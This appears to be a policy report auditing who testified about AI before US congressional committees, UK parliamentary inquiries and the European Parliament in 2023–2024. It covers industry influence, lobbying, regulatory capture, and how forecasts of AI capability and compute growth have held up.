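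Three subcommittees of the Senate Judiciary Committee each covered part of the subject. The subcommittee on privacy and technology held the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Leach coded, four of which are in the table. The other two covered journalism on 10 January 2024 and election deepfakes on 16 April 2024. Most of the journalism witnesses were heads of media organisations. The election witnesses were three founders of companies that clone voices or detect fakes, and David Scanlan, who runs New Hampshire's elections as its secretary of state.

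Another subcommittee examined human rights in June 2023, and the intellectual property subcommittee covered patents, copyright and digital replicas. At its July 2023 copyright hearing, companies that train image generators appeared opposite an artist and a record company. A House Judiciary subcommittee had already heard a composer, a songwriter, a photographer, a copyright lawyer and a computer scientist on 17 May. In April 2024 the senators held a hearing on the NO FAKES Act, which would prohibit AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness made without consent. Witnesses there could argue over the wording of a bill, while most of the 2023 panels had been asked for general advice.

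In the House, the Science Committee treated AI mainly as a research policy issue. In June 2023 its chairman, Frank Lucas, asked how Congress could support AI innovation in the national interest. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, looked forward to hearing from "stakeholders from industry, academia, and venture capital" (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The panel included all three groups and two heads of think tanks, but nobody representing workers. On 18 October two of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on risk management. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (House Science Committee, 2023) lists first among the witnesses Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that January.

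The House Energy and Commerce Committee held its five hearings within eight weeks. Four subcommittees took up data, energy, communications and health, and the full committee questioned officials from government departments on 13 December. According to Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on Safeguarding Data and Innovation*, witnesses at the data hearing on 18 October included Victoria Espinel, head of the trade body BSA, Raffi Krikorian of Emerson Collective, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Holds First AI Hearing* reports that at the December session the chair and the senior Democrat both presented a national privacy standard as the foundation for AI rules.

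The witnesses at the 31 October 2023 hearing on work were an executive at Workday, which sells personnel software; a consultant; an employment lawyer; and the founder of a project to bring technology jobs to Black residents of Tulsa. No union witness testified, but the next day Schumer held a closed forum on the same subject with leaders from five unions.

When legislators first took up AI and energy, they asked what AI could do for the grid and for science. In September 2023 the Senate energy committee asked about the Energy Department's role in keeping the United States competitive, and in October a House subcommittee held a hearing called "The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Powering America's Energy Future". By 21 May 2024 the Senate committee had turned to growing demand for electricity. Its witnesses included the head of the utility American Electric Power and an executive of the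 chipmaker Micron, a large electricity customer.

The Joint Economic Committee, which has members from both chambers and studies the economy but doesn't write bills, held its hearing two weeks later. None of the four witnesses worked for an AI company. *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth* (Miller, 2024) describes a discussion that ranged from automating paperwork in healthcare to training language models on the Energy Department's scientific data.

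### Who came back and who stayed away

A small group of people appeared repeatedly. Matheny had testified at three hearings by the end of June 2023, including one before the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 8 March. Chowdhury testified twice and attended the first closed forum. Bengio and Russell testified together before the Judiciary subcommittee in July and later both attended the forum on catastrophic risk. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance and Curtis LeGeyt of the National Association of Broadcasters attended the forum on copyright and testified at the journalism hearing six weeks later.

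Counting these people by sector requires checking their employer at each appearance. Mądry testified in March 2023 as a professor at MIT. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists him as OpenAI's head of preparedness nine months later. Giving him one affiliation throughout would either understate the industry's presence or misdescribe his March testimony.

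People harmed by AI seldom testified. In March 2023, Hickok urged members to hear from people "falsely identified by facial recognition" and from those denied credit or jobs by biased systems, according to a press report kept by CAIDP, the centre she chairs. Committees did hear from a few victims of fraud. Jennifer DeStefano told the Senate human rights subcommittee that June about a call in which someone used what sounded like her daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping. Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer who nearly paid a similar caller, testified to the Senate's committee on ageing in November. Both had stories that were easy to tell in five minutes. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn that a machine made the decision, so such witnesses are much harder to find.

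Artists got a hearing mainly when the subject was copyright or their own likeness. Unions were scarcer still.

### How parties shaped the panels

Republicans held the House majority in 2023, so they controlled its panels. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024) labels only one of the five witnesses at the December hearing, Chowdhury, as a "Minority Witness". The other four came from a right-leaning think tank, a law school and two trade bodies. The record of the March hearing has no such label, although Courthouse News called Hickok "the Democrats' witness". If that is right, the minority chose one of the four witnesses in March and one of the five in December. Official records evidently don't always show who invited each witness, so an auditor cannot confidently classify witnesses by party.

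Members also add documents to the record, so business groups could put their views before the committee without having a witness on the panel. Mace submitted statements from four outside groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, at the December hearing, and another Republican submitted comments from Workday. The index lists no outside document submitted by a Democrat.

Witnesses did not always follow the line of the party that invited them. Hammond, of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, praised the Democratic administration's order for requiring disclosures and basic safety tests for the most powerful future models. He complained that it might do too little to get the government itself to use AI.

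Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) describes using an AI topic model, software that sorts text by subject, to analyse what lawmakers said at the 28 hearings. Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to bring up discrimination, misinformation and labour.

At the December hearing, Mace said that if the United States fell behind China in AI, "all other risks seem tame by comparison". But she also listed algorithmic bias and threats to privacy among the dangers her subcommittee had examined. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, warned that without continued investment the country would fall behind, particularly behind China.

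Chamber of Progress also found that Congress's focus moved during the year from a new federal agency to rules for particular uses of AI. This finding warrants more caution. The organisation calls itself a centre-left coalition for the technology industry and has corporate partners, though it says they have no vote or veto over its positions. IBM had asked for such rules in May, and many companies preferred them to a new regulator. The shift was also uneven, since Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent oversight body for AI as late as September. The study analyses lawmakers' words, so it does not show whether industry dominated the witness lists.

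### The closed forums

Schumer announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology developing so quickly. He hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, lists who attended each forum.

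| Date (2023) | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as health and finance | 16 |
| 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
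| 6 December | National security | 21 |

The figures add up to 165, the number of guests reported in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, a Fortune article (Lazzaro, 2023). This total counts people once for each forum they attended. Miller wrote that only two people attended more than once, but the lists show at least four. Schmidt attended the first and last forums, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, attended the second and eighth. Alex Karp of Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association were at the national security forum, and CDIA's *Topics and Issues*, drawing on news reports, places both at the first forum too. At most 161 different people took part, which fits the "more than 150 experts" in the 2024 policy roadmap of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the four hosts' name for themselves.

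Some organisations attended more often than any individual. Microsoft sent different people to the forums on the workforce, elections and national security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, sent a different representative to each of three forums.

The opening forum drew the most criticism. About 60 per cent of the participants were well-known figures from large technology companies, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. More than 65 senators came but could not ask questions, and the press could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was there, called closed sessions for "tech giants" a "terrible precedent" for making laws. Lazzaro incorrectly wrote that only powerful technology executives had been invited. Roll Call's *Musk, Zuckerberg among tech titans converging for Senate AI forum* (2023) listed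 Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology among those expected, and both attended.

Later sessions had a broader mix. By the end of the sixth forum, Miller counted 108 participants, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 academics. Industry's share of the five sessions after the first was a little over a third. Through the seventh forum, 13 of 127 participants came from unions, eight of them at just two sessions, on the workforce and on copyright. Ballantyne and one other union representative attended the last two forums, bringing the total to 15 of 165, or 9 per cent.

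Miller thought the national security forum was perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Of its 21 participants, only two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union. When technology companies asked the government to make "big bets" on AI, the union's president, Matthew Biggs, objected that this meant betting billions of taxpayers' dollars. Participants said little about whether the military should be spending more on AI at all.

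An invitation did not guarantee equal speaking time. The forum on high-impact uses gave 16 people two hours, which left little time for anyone who did not speak up early. Several attendees told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, who ran the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of that time. Dominique Harrison, who studies technology and racial equity, had no chance to raise her hand again to talk about unfair lending.

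### The charge that industry dominated

Leach made the charge against the Judiciary hearings. Ryan-Mosely, reporting for MIT Technology Review, made it against the forums, writing that the first one's guest list "heavily favored" technology executives. Kak told Energy and Commerce that companies could benefit from a slow process even without winning the argument, because building an entirely new framework for AI delays action and gives the existing companies more influence over what it covers. She wanted Congress to work from existing privacy, consumer and competition law.

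Russell also complained to Miller that financial interest affects testimony. Schumer had asked everyone at the forum on catastrophic risk to state their p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Russell said that several participants answered zero, and that they "coincided almost perfectly" with those who had money at stake. Russell had taken a side himself, having signed a public letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models. Nobody published the answers, so outsiders cannot check his account.

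Senators defended the guest lists by saying they needed to hear from people with first-hand knowledge of the technology. On the eve of the first forum, MeriTalk reported, Heinrich and Rounds said it was meant to give members of Congress information from people working with AI, as groundwork for a bipartisan bill. The argument has considerable merit, because in 2023 only the developers knew how their unreleased models performed or how much they cost to train, and a committee that excluded them would have had to guess. Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and attended the seventh forum, also defended the closed-door format, telling Lazzaro that the senators asked well-informed questions and that nobody was performing for television.

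The defence fits only some of the people companies sent. Of the 18 appearances by company staff in the twelve hearings, eight were by people whose main expertise was building AI systems. Six were by lawyers or policy specialists, who could explain what their employer wanted from Congress but knew less about what its models could do. Policy staff could also work on testimony without appearing. Bloomberg Law interviewed an IBM policy fellow who had helped prepare the company's May 2023 testimony.

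The Judiciary subcommittee also heard from former insiders Saunders, Toner and Mitchell in September 2024. Blumenthal opened that session by recalling that earlier hearings had featured industry leaders, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. By then the subcommittee had been hearing testimony on AI for 16 months.

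## Witnesses before the UK and European Parliaments

In the US Congress, 18 committees asked questions about AI. In the UK Parliament, three committees did most of the work on AI in 2023, and each produced a report on one subject, which makes it much easier to establish who spoke. The European Parliament held its main expert hearings on the AI Act before 2023, and companies then made their case to members in private meetings.

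### The Lords inquiry on large language models

An appendix to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) lists the 41 people whom members questioned between September and November 2023. The table groups them by employer. People with two posts appear under their university, and investors and lawyers in private practice count as company staff, as in the figures for Congress.

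| Affiliation | Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Ben Brooks (Stability AI), Peter Waggett (IBM), Zoë Webster (BT), Francesco Marconi (Applied XL), Nathan Benaich (Air Street Capital), Phil Blunsom (Cohere), Lyric Jain (Logically), Chris Anley (NCC Group), Arnav Joshi (Clifford Chance), Richard Mollet (RELX), Moez Draief (Mozilla.ai), Irene Solaiman (Hugging Face), Adriano Koshiyama (Holistic AI), Owen Larter (Microsoft), Rob Sherman (Meta), Jonas Andrulis (Aleph Alpha), Zoubin Ghahramani (Google DeepMind) | 17 (41%) |
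| Trade bodies | Katherine Holden (techUK), Dan Conway (Publishers Association) | 2 (5%) |
| Universities | Neil Lawrence (Cambridge), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Wendy Hall (Southampton), Muffy Calder (Glasgow), Anu Bradford (Columbia), Mark MacCarthy (Georgetown), Hayleigh Bosher (Brunel), John McDermid (York) | 8 (20%) |
| Research institutes, think tanks and innovation centres | Jean Innes and Florian Ostmann (Alan Turing Institute), Michael Birtwistle (Ada Lovelace Institute), Paul Triolo (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Jeremy Silver (Digital Catapult) | 5 (12%) |
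| Government | Ian Hogarth (Frontier AI Taskforce), Angela McLean (chief scientific adviser), Viscount Camrose, Lizzie Greenhalgh and Sam Cannicott (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) | 5 (12%) |
| Regulators | Hayley Fletcher (Competition and Markets Authority), Yih-Choung Teh (Ofcom), Stephen Almond (Information Commissioner's Office), Anna Boaden (Equality and Human Rights Commission) | 4 (10%) |

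Of the 17 company witnesses, ten were researchers, technical managers or founders, six were lawyers or policy staff, and one, Benaich, was an investor. Microsoft and Meta sent policy staff, while Google DeepMind sent its vice-president of research. Some witnesses could therefore say more than others, from their own work, about what their company's next model would do.

OpenAI sent written evidence but no witness, and Anthropic sent neither. The committee questioned nobody from a union, although the National Union of Journalists and the Writers' Guild of Great Britain both wrote to it. The copyright panel consisted of a lawyer, an academic and two people from publishing, with no AI developer. Microsoft and Meta appeared at a later session.

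The members also read over 900 pages of written evidence, visited Google and held roundtables with small businesses. On 14 September the chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to ten regulators about the inquiry, and UK Parliament's list of the correspondence shows that all ten replied. The record therefore contains much more from regulators than the testimony of the four who appeared.

The committee asked for an outlook of one to three years, and later sections of this report check the forecasts it collected. It is hard to tell from the committee's report who made each forecast, because the chapter on trends combines evidence from witnesses, published research and the members' own judgement. Three consecutive forecasts concern AI that controls moving machines, sudden leaps in problem-solving, and AI that helps to build AI. Their footnotes cite government papers, academic articles and online essays,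 but no evidence given to the inquiry. These forecasts are therefore the committee's own and should not be attributed to any witness.

### Regulatory capture and conflicts of interest

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that there was a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. It said this could happen if companies lobby for favourable rules, officials without technical knowledge come to rely on a few industry experts, or everyone involved starts to think alike. Any of these could produce rules that keep new competitors out of the market.

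Lawrence told the committee that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". The American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that large AI companies must not be allowed to form a "government-protected cartel" on the strength of speculative claims about risk. The firm invests in start-ups that might have to compete with such a cartel, so it had a commercial interest in the committee's conclusions, as does a large developer that warns of catastrophe and asks for licensing.

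The committee's evidence was mostly testimony of this kind, together with signs of growing contact between industry and government. It mentioned new industry groups, including one led by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and press reports that technology companies were paying the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI. In discussing capture, it identified no British rule that companies had already shaped to their advantage, so its finding is a warning about the future.

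The members thought outside expertise would become more important and did not want officials to avoid industry. As safeguards, they proposed that the government measure how new rules affect competition, appoint people to argue against its own proposals, train officials better and publish draft technical standards for consultation. When members asked Camrose what his department was doing about the problem, he spoke of removing barriers for smaller companies but suggested no new safeguards.

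The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already expressed a similar suspicion in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The committee accepted that legislators could not responsibly ignore AI leaders who called for new rules, but added that businesses sometimes use regulation to defend a strong position against newcomers.

The Lords used Hogarth as their example when discussing conflicts of interest. He and his investment platform had invested in businesses directly connected with the policy he was now leading. When the government announced his appointment in June 2023, it said he had agreed to several measures, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Foundation models are large models, such as LLMs, that developers can adapt to many tasks.

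Members questioned Hogarth in public and the department's most senior official, Sarah Munby, in private. They found no suggestion that his investments had influenced his appointment or government policy, and they praised him for accepting a financial loss to do the job. But they complained that the government had set no deadline for confirming that the measures covering his investments were complete, and that the public knew too little about what those measures were. The committee asked for a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

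The committee also had ties to organisations that gave evidence. Its specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, was a research director at the Alan Turing Institute, which supplied two of the 41 witnesses and a written submission. Wooldridge agreed not to disclose information about the inquiry and, while it lasted, to stay out of the institute's policy work on the inquiry's core subjects. One committee member, Baroness Wheatcroft, chaired the appointments and oversight committee of the Financial Times, which submitted evidence. Both declared these interests in the report.

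### The Commons inquiry

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its interim report, published in August 2023, began with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, as was fashionable at the time. The final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), lists 33 witnesses.

| Date (2023) | Main subject | Witnesses |
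|---|---|---|
| 25 January | AI in general | Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen (Oxford), Katherine Holden (techUK), Manish Patel (Jiva.ai) |
| 22 February | Companies and research | Adrian Joseph (BT), Jen Gennai (Google), Hugh Milward (Microsoft), Wendy Hall (Southampton), Nigel Shadbolt (Oxford) |
| 8 March | Medicine | Andrew Hopkins (Exscientia), Delmiro Fernandez-Reyes (University College London), Mihaela van der Schaar (Cambridge) |
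| 29 March | Education | Rose Luckin (University College London), Daisy Christodoulou (No More Marking), Matthew Glanville (International Baccalaureate), Joel Kenyon (a London science teacher) |
| 10 May | Music, acting and copyright | Jamie Njoku-Goodwin (UK Music), Paul Fleming (the actors' union Equity), Coran Darling (DLA Piper), Hayleigh Bosher (Brunel) |
| 24 May | Policing and facial recognition | Lindsey Chiswick (Metropolitan Police), Tony Mansfield (National Physical Laboratory), Michael Birtwistle (Ada Lovelace Institute), Marion Oswald (Northumbria and the Alan Turing Institute) |
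| 25 October | Regulation | Melanie Dawes (Ofcom), Will Hayter (Competition and Markets Authority), John Edwards (Information Commissioner), Kate Jones (Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum), Jessica Rusu (Financial Conduct Authority) |
| 8 November | AI Safety Summit | Matt Clifford (the Prime Minister's representative), Emran Mian (science department) |
| 13 December | Government policy | Michelle Donelan (Secretary of State), Sarah Munby (science department) |

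Eleven of the 33 worked for the government, a regulator or another public body, nine for universities, and seven for companies. Two came from trade bodies, and two worked in schools or examinations. The other two were Birtwistle and the union leader Fleming. This committee heard from more people who use AI in their work than the Lords did. Kenyon, for example, taught science at a secondary school in Southall.

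All nine witnesses after the interim report were ministers, officials or regulators, so the inquiry heard in person from companies, academics and the one union only between January and May 2023. Osborne and Cohen testified at the first session, seven weeks before GPT-4 came out, so they were describing earlier models.

The committee also published over 100 written submissions. Contributors included Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and the Trades Union Congress, as well as the chair of a Nottingham charity and a group that collects schoolchildren's views for Parliament. The charity chair and the schoolchildren's group would have had no equivalent way to contribute in Washington, where witnesses were invited.

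Hall, Holden, Bosher and Birtwistle testified to both this inquiry and the Lords one, so the two totals add up to 74 appearances by 70 people.

### The weapons inquiry and other UK sessions

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a special committee on AI in weapon systems, at the suggestion of the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Drone Wars UK campaigns on armed drones and submitted evidence to the committee.

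The House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee heard from military software developers, scholars of war, opponents of the technology and people who would order its use. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), lists Courtney Bowman of Palantir, Kenneth Payne of King's College London and James Black of RAND Europe among the witnesses on 20 April. Bowman's colleague Shyam Sankar had testified to the US Senate Armed Services Committee the day before. At another session, the Lords committee questioned Jurriaan van Diggelen, Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton and Calder, who also appeared before the LLM inquiry.

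The panel on 29 June consisted of Laura Nolan, a software engineer who had left Google over its work on a Pentagon drone project; Taniel Yusef of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; and Christian Enemark of the University of Southampton. The defence procurement minister, James Cartlidge, answered questions on 7 September alongside a general and a senior official.

Yasmin Afina, an early witness, urged members to look beyond autonomous weapons to software for making strategic decisions and gathering the intelligence behind a strike. Militaries were likely to adopt such software sooner. The distinction matters for scoring because claims about decision software differ from claims about weapons that choose their own targets.

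Other committees considered AI as part of a wider subject, usually with a narrower range of witnesses. The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) shows that all five witnesses on 27 February 2024 came from companies: Lockheed Martin, Leonardo, Anduril, Palantir and Faculty AI. In December 2024 the Culture, Media and Sport Committee held a session on AI for its inquiry *British film and high-end television 2* (2024). It invited a co-founder of Metaphysic, which makes AI effects for films, and a producer from Deep Fusion Films.

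### Brussels had heard its experts early

The European Parliament held its main expert hearing on the AI Act on 21 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The internal market and civil liberties committees ran it jointly. IEU Monitoring, a news service, reported that one panel would cover the law's scope and another its treatment of high-risk systems. Speakers included Russell, Max Tegmark of MIT, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies and Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI. The industry committee debated the proposal the same day, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs seek to strike a balance on definition of artificial intelligence systems*.

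ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* reports that Muller pointed out that the draft left out general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for many different tasks. General-purpose AI became the hardest question in the negotiations a year later.

Before that, a special committee on AI had organised hearings with the Parliament's permanent committees. For a hearing on 1 July 2021, it and the economic committee listed speakers from EU financial regulators, the bank BNP Paribas and two consumer organisations. It held another hearing, on jobs, with the employment committee. These hearings fall outside the audit's two years, but they explain why Brussels produced so little testimony in 2023. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported that by 30 June 2022 members were working through some 3,000 amendments.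 They spent the next year negotiating the text among themselves.

The European Parliament's public record for 2023 and 2024 is thin. It has no counterpart to the UK Parliament's witness appendices, so readers must check each committee's programmes and recordings, and a gap in them does not prove that a committee heard nobody. The fullest programme is for a workshop, not a committee hearing, that the Parliament's science and technology panel held on 7 November 2023, described in the European Parliament's *Generative AI* (2023). The seven outside speakers, none of whom worked for a large American developer, were Jan Hajič of Charles University, François Yvon of the French research agency CNRS, Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, Andrejs Vasiļjevs of the Latvian language technology company Tilde, Ana Garcia Robles of the Big Data Value Association, Kris Shrishak of the Irish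 Council for Civil Liberties and Yordanka Ivanova of the European Commission.

After the June 2024 European elections, committees turned to carrying out the law. In September, the culture committee questioned two of the Commission's directors-general on several subjects, including the supervision of AI. Szczepanski (2024), in *Roberto Viola and Pia Arhenkilde Hansen unveil the new season*, found the debate relatively superficial. In December, Brando Benifei, a member of the internal market committee, briefed it on the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI (Agence Europe, *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*). Public hearings on AI returned later, and in March 2026 three committees held one on elections.

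National parliaments also questioned experts about the AI Act, in hearings separate from the European Parliament's. The German Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation. According to the Bundestag's *Public hearing on generative artificial intelligence* (2023), members sent questions in advance, asking among other things whether risk-based rules could work for generative AI at all. The law professor Hacker (2023) answered them point by point in a written statement. Muller (2023), who also took part, told the committee in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* that proposals for general-purpose AI by then ranged from excluding it from the Act entirely to giving it a separate status. In Denmark, two parliamentary committees held a hearing on AI and ethics on 23 May 2024, with the academics Peter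 Schneider-Kamp and Anne Gerdes among the speakers.

### How companies reached members of the European Parliament

*Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, gives the best numbers on private contacts. From members' published records of their meetings with lobbyists, it counted the meetings whose title or related file mentioned AI in any language. Records collected on 12 October 2023 listed 277 such meetings that year. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185, or 67 per cent, up from 56 per cent between 2019 and 2022. Civil society groups accounted for about 10 per cent, down from 13 per cent.

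Members held 225 of the 277 meetings before the Parliament voted on its position in June. They held 67 in March alone, when the two members steering the bill proposed strict rules for systems such as ChatGPT. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. OpenAI, which had not previously been among the leading lobbyists, had seven over the year.

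The meeting records miss many conversations because, until November 2023, the Parliament required only committee chairs and members responsible for a bill to publish their meetings. A search for AI in meeting titles also misses a meeting listed as "digital policy". The study left a lobbyist's type blank if it found no public information, and roughly 64 meetings fall into neither the business nor the civil society group. Even if civil society had held all 64, business would still have had about twice as many.

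It is harder to find out what companies told members of the Parliament, because members are exempt from the freedom of information requests that the public can use to get the Commission's minutes. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT, assured her it was doing all it could to make AI safe and asked for "flexibility". She also recalled that Microsoft's ethics staff preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. This is one member's recollection, and she favoured strict rules.

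Some lobbying happened at public events. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) describes a Politico conference in April 2022, sponsored by Google, where Google vice-president Marian Croak argued that companies adapting a general-purpose model to a risky use should carry the burden of complying, rather than the company that built it. Benifei, one of the two members steering the bill, and Axel Voss, who followed it for the centre-right group, were also on the programme. Croak's argument was much like one that might be made at a committee hearing, but no committee had chosen who would answer it.

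Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying campaign appears to have worked. In March the bill's two leading members wanted to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk by default, but in June the Parliament adopted lighter, separate duties for foundation models. The sequence fits the group's explanation, but lobbying was probably one cause among several. Voss and others on the right had also objected to the March proposal, and the June text still contained duties that the companies went on to fight.

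### The witness mix compared

The table uses the same categories for two sets of congressional hearings and two UK inquiries. The first column covers the six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings that Leach studied. The second covers the twelve hearings listed in the previous section, four of which are also in the first column. "Business" combines company staff and trade bodies.

| | Senate subcommittee | Twelve hearings in Congress | Lords, LLMs | Commons |
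|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances | 21 | 49 | 41 | 33 |
| Company staff | 10 | 18 | 17 | 7 |
| Trade bodies | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Universities | 5 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Think tanks and research institutes | 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Government, regulators and public bodies | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Others, including unions | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Business share of all appearances | 57% | 45% | 46% | 27% |
| Business share without public officials | 60% | 46% | 59% | 41% |

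With officials excluded, the Lords and the Senate subcommittee depended on business witnesses almost equally. The Lords appear much less dependent when officials are counted, because a UK inquiry normally ends by questioning the regulators and ministers who will receive its recommendations. Congress tended to question officials at separate hearings, such as the Energy and Commerce session of December 2023, none of which is in the table. The officials' evidence was useful, but we can learn little from it about which outsiders a committee chose to hear.

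The figures also depend on how borderline witnesses are classified. Counting people with a second post in a company as business would raise the business share of Commons witnesses, excluding officials, from 41 to 50 per cent, because Osborne had co-founded Mind Foundry and Luckin directed the company Educate. Not counting lawyers in private practice would lower it to 36 per cent. For the Lords, the same changes, with the investor Benaich also not counted as business, give a range of 53 to 63 per cent. The gap between the two UK inquiries remains under all these choices, but a difference of two or three points between London and Washington is too small to be meaningful.

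A fair column for the European Parliament isn't possible. Corporate Europe Observatory's 67 per cent figure counts a company once for every meeting it attended, and it depends on who asked to see members as well as whom members wanted to see. The congressional figures cover only hearings selected for this audit, whereas each UK column covers one complete inquiry. Every column leaves out written evidence, which anyone in the UK could submit.

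How easily OpenAI's claims to legislators can be checked depends on the form of the record. In Washington, Altman answered senators under oath and on video. In London, the company put its views in a public document, but members could not question it about them in a public session. In Brussels, it met members privately, and the official record of each meeting contains little more than a date and a subject.

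## Claims about how fast AI would improve

Many of the policies that witnesses proposed depended on a guess about how fast AI would improve. Licensing powerful models is more urgent if human-level AI is three years away than if it is fifty, and senators heard both estimates. Testing these guesses means comparing what AI could do when the witnesses spoke with what it can do now.

### Progress since GPT-4

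METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. METR estimates that the horizon was about five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about an hour for the best models in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The increase from five minutes to 27 hours over 44 months is a little over eight doublings, or one about every five months, so progress has sped up. The comparison over the whole period is rough because METR had to write harder tasks for the newest models.

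The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for models, because the solver has to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to the organisers, ARC Prize, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

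The third version puts the solver in interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) launched *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Developers can train for a famous test, so these scores probably overstate the models' abilities somewhat, but that alone falls far short of explaining such a large rise in eight months.

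### Compute and cost

At the first Lords session on LLMs, in September 2023, Lord Hall asked the witnesses what was hype and what was reality over the next three years. Hogarth replied that if he had to choose, he "would pick underhyped", because people do not think intuitively in exponentials. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he based this on compute, saying that developers had given their models 100 million times more of it over a decade. He thought growth might slow, but told members to allow for "as much as a six orders of magnitude increase" (a million-fold) over the next ten years.

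The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave a lower figure for the past decade, a 55-million-fold increase, which it took from a government paper. Both figures work out at about sixfold growth a year. Hogarth's upper limit for the next decade requires less:

1,000,000<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 4 times a year

Growth has kept to that pace so far. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or 3.9-fold a year.

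Keeping up this pace until September 2033 would be much harder. A model with a million times GPT-4's compute would need about 42,000 times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, so at the same price per operation this model would cost about $20 trillion. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, it would still cost about $2 trillion. Hogarth's forecast remains open, and a smaller increase would not contradict it because he said "as much as".

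"Underhyped" is harder to score because it depends on what people expected. One baseline is the committee's February 2024 report, which said that LLMs "struggle with multi-step tasks" and that some improvement was highly likely within three years. Public models can now do some jobs that would take a skilled person more than three working days, so Hogarth's judgement held up against that baseline.

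In written evidence to the same inquiry, Epoch AI estimated that developing a state-of-the-art model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years, or by September 2026. The committee noted that further infrastructure costs could be substantial.

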